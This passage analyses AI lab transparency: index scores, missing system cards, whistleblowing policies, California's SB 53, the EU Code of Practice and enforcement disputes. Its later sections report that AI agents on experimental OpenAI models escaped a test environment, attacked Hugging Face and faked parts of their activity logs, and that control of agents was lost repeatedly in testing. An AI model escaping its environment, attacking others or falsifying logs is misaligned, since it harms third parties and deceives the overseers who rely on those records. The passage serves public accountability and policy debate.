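Wan and colleagues found the weakest evidence for the promise to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need to run a copy. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights. That doesn't show that the 11 had poor security, because a company can protect its weights well without publishing anything about it.

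In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The two sets of companies differ, so this isn't a clean measure of progress, but Wan and colleagues say some companies made new disclosures in response to the index's questions. Anthropic earned its point with a separate report on its security measures and OpenAI with a blog post, so neither needed a hub. The new disclosures suggest that specific questions from outsiders can lead companies to disclose more than a general promise to be transparent does.

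The Future of Life Institute's experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse this change in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### A model without its own card: GPT-5.4 Pro

Both indices concentrate on each company's main model, so they can easily miss gaps in what it discloses about its other models. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it published a system card for the Thinking version but not for Pro, the more powerful and expensive version.

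Critics argue that OpenAI tested the weaker product, Thinking, and relied on those results to release the stronger one, Pro. Safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, so the most capable version matters most. If Pro can solve harder problems in mathematics and programming, it may also give better help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and the results for Thinking can't rule that out.

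OpenAI had already skipped a separate card when it released o3-pro in June 2025. It referred readers to the card for o3, explaining that both used the same underlying model. A Pro version spends more computation on each question but has the same weights and safety training, so it should refuse roughly the same requests. Repeating every test for each setting of one model would also take time that OpenAI could spend testing new models.

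That argument is reasonable for refusals but much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the extra computation is meant to produce better answers. OpenAI seems to have recognised this in August 2025, when it accepted most of the GPT-5 Thinking results as sufficient for GPT-5 Pro but tested Pro separately for biological risk. It knew that more computation could raise the scores, and the standard version was already close to the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

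OpenAI could reply that a separate test of Pro matters less once the standard version has crossed that threshold, because the stronger safeguards then apply to both. That would answer the objection for this threshold, but it wouldn't show how far above it Pro is or whether Pro is near the next one. A short addendum with only the capability tests would have solved most of the problem, and OpenAI has written addenda for smaller changes.

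The gap doesn't appear in either index. The Stanford researchers scored o3 and its card, although OpenAI's submission cites the launch of o3-pro as an example of its release notes. The Future of Life Institute published its grades four months after GPT-5.4 Pro came out. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and praised its broad set of tests, and the institute's main recommendations to OpenAI don't mention the Pro version.

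### A link in place of a policy: whistleblowing

A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them if they do. It matters to outsiders because employees are among the few people who can contradict what a company publishes about itself. Sixteen of the roughly 35 questions in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey are about whistleblowing.

When asked about its whistleblowing policy in the institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic pointed to its Transparency Hub but had not published the policy itself. Without the text, readers couldn't tell who the policy covered, what the people it covered could report, or whether they could go to a regulator without telling the company first.

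Researchers at Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic a point for disclosing a whistleblower policy, based on a passage in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that passage, Anthropic promises staff a way to report anonymously if the company breaks the Responsible Scaling Policy, and writes that it "will also establish a policy governing noncompliance reporting" to protect them from retaliation. This is a promise to write a policy, and it covers only breaches of that one document. The passage doesn't explain how an employee could report other concerns, such as misleading figures on the hub.

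OpenAI earned the same point but disclosed much more, so the scores alone don't show the difference between the two companies. It published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. According to OpenAI's submission to Stanford CRFM, the policy forbids retaliation, describes a 24-hour anonymous hotline, explains who investigates reports, and confirms that employees can go directly to government agencies.

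The Future of Life Institute has separate indicators for how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's record and culture. But it combines these with an assessment of the company's legal structure into a single governance grade. In 2026, Anthropic got a B and OpenAI got a C.

In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute told three Chinese companies to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, but its main recommendations to Anthropic did not mention one. Anthropic may have published its policy by then, but the recommendations don't show whether it had.

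## What SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required AI companies to publish some of what they used to disclose by choice. It doesn't require a transparency hub, and a company can meet its publication duties with a safety framework and a system card. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply five months earlier, but most of the information they require goes to officials and business customers.

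### SB 53: who must publish what

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

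Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller company's report needs only basic information, most of which an ordinary product page would cover: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

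A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and whatever else it did to follow its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card, so the law created little new paperwork for companies that already wrote good ones. The law doesn't require a developer to use outside evaluators for a particular model, and one that used none can apparently comply by saying so.

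The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Hallucinations and hateful text fall well outside this definition, so the law excludes nearly everything that OpenAI measured on its Safety Evaluations Hub.

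Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It also writes its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new transparency report, which matters for cases like GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without a separate card.

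A company can change its framework at any time, even to weaken it, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is stricter than Anthropic's practice on its hub, where it has reworded commitments without giving a date or a reason.

The rule most relevant to hubs is SB 53's ban on misleading statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it should also cover statements on a hub. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

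Companies may redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. This lets readers see that something is missing, which they can't do with a hub page. Companies must also keep the full text for five years.

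Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Since a large developer has revenue above $500 million, one violation can cost it less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they must publish but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. It must tell those employees their rights, but it doesn't have to publish its whistleblower policy. SB 53 protects only reports about catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, so an employee who reported a false count of banned accounts on a hub would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

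New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### The EU Code: mostly for officials

The EU's binding law is the AI Act. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

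The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Providers that don't adhere to the Code must still comply with the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate their compliance by other means.

Under the transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice, a signatory fills in a standard form describing its model and keeps it up to date. It gives relevant parts to companies that build products on the model, and to the EU's AI Office when the office asks. It also publishes contact details for requesting this information. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more but doesn't require it.

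Under the safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a Model Report. They must publish summaries of these documents only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. In practice, the company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary. The AI Office should therefore learn more than SB 53 requires companies to publish, though the European public may learn less.

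The EU Model Report is a detailed case, written for a regulator, for why a model's risks are acceptable. The "Model Reports" on Anthropic's hub are separate summaries. They reveal very little about what Anthropic sent the AI Office, and publishing them doesn't fulfill the duty to send the EU report.

The Act's obligations started on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a much larger maximum penalty than California's. For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. It is unclear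 whether the AI Office has used any of these powers yet.

### What the hubs still publish by choice

The table compares the main contents of the two companies' hubs with these rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires many online services to publish figures on content moderation.

| Hub content | Must SB 53 companies publish it? | Must EU Code signatories disclose it to officials? | Does another law apply? | What remains voluntary |
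|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes, large developers must publish summaries and results | Yes, in the EU Model Report; a public summary only where necessary | RAISE Act, from 2027 | Detail beyond the summaries |
| Hallucination and jailbreak scores | No, unless a test is part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Only where relevant to systemic risk | No general duty to publish | Nearly all of it |
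| Account bans | No | No | DSA, for some moderation in the EU | Worldwide counts |
| Government requests for data | No | No | DSA, for some orders from EU authorities | Worldwide counts |
| Lists of commitments | No | No | No | All of it |

The law's disclosure requirements are strongest on the subjects that system cards already covered best. Publishing the figures found only on hubs, such as Anthropic's half-yearly count of banned accounts, remains almost entirely voluntary. Anthropic could remove the worldwide count without breaking SB 53. Publishing a false count probably wouldn't violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements either, because the number of banned accounts has little bearing on catastrophic risk, but it might violate ordinary consumer protection law.

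Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on training data disclosure in the Stanford index, but the law now requires some disclosure. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and a separate California law, AB 2013, has required a high-level summary since 1 January 2026. Sokhansanj notes in a legal commentary on AB 2013 that Anthropic and OpenAI have posted their summaries, while xAI has sued to block the requirement. xAI argues that the state is taking its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forcing it to speak in violation of the First. If the free-speech argument succeeds, companies could try it against SB 53 as well.

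Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it treats the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the RSP's pledge to pause development. SB 53's 30-day rule applied only if the compliance framework changed too. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP doesn't violate SB 53's requirement to follow the framework.

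This arguably lets Anthropic take credit for ambitious promises while being liable only for modest ones. The ban on misleading statements limits that somewhat, since it covers what Anthropic says about managing catastrophic risk in either document. But if every promise were enforceable, a sensible legal department would cut the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company thinks it ought to do.

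Anthropic's transparency hub hosts its DSA report, which the law requires, next to enforcement figures that the company publishes voluntarily. A reader who doesn't know the law can't easily tell which of these Anthropic would be free to remove.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had spotted the missing pledges on Anthropic's site, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It was the first such accusation against any company. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

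SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If that is correct, OpenAI broke the law as well as its promise.

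OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in tests, and that internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, its case depends on measuring this kind of autonomy, and OpenAI says it has no definitive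 test for it and relies on proxies.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework first, which SB 53 allows. OpenAI arguably had to publish a revised framework and a justification if the sentence in the system card changed what the framework required, but not if it only explained what the framework already meant. Good faith might excuse a misleading statement, but the statute contains no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

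Only a court could settle the question, and only the attorney general could bring the penalty case. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Still, the Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the card, so outsiders could compare them.

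### The attack on Hugging Face

California eventually sued OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public learned about it from OpenAI. In August, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

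SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but that means damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident arguably fits this last category, because outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the state evidently disagreed.

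Even if the state had required a report, the public wouldn't have seen it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregate information, starting in 2027. At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

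The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on violations of other laws, though, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

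No court has ruled on these allegations, but they concern the kind of claim that a reader of a safety page can't check. If the state is right, it took a subpoena to get even a partial count of the incidents.

Independent investigators could fill some of this gap, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to admit them. OpenAI chose to give access to the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. By September 2026 the legislature had passed another bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

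### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require monitoring them for serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

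OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it might not cover an agent that hijacks a public website without taking anything confidential. A duty to monitor also wouldn't require companies to publish what they find, so the public might learn nothing more unless the legislature added a reporting rule.

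Some people suspect that OpenAI has a commercial motive for requesting more regulation. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra staff and technology needed to comply could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, OpenAI itself warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often couldn't.

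The suspicion is reasonable, but SB 53's current thresholds weaken it. Few startups can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If the legislature kept those limits, most of the cost would fall on companies like Anthropic, Google and Meta, which can pay. Shielding large companies from competition becomes a serious worry if lawmakers later extend the rules to smaller developers. Kimura himself thinks the proposal could both help OpenAI commercially and be necessary for safety.
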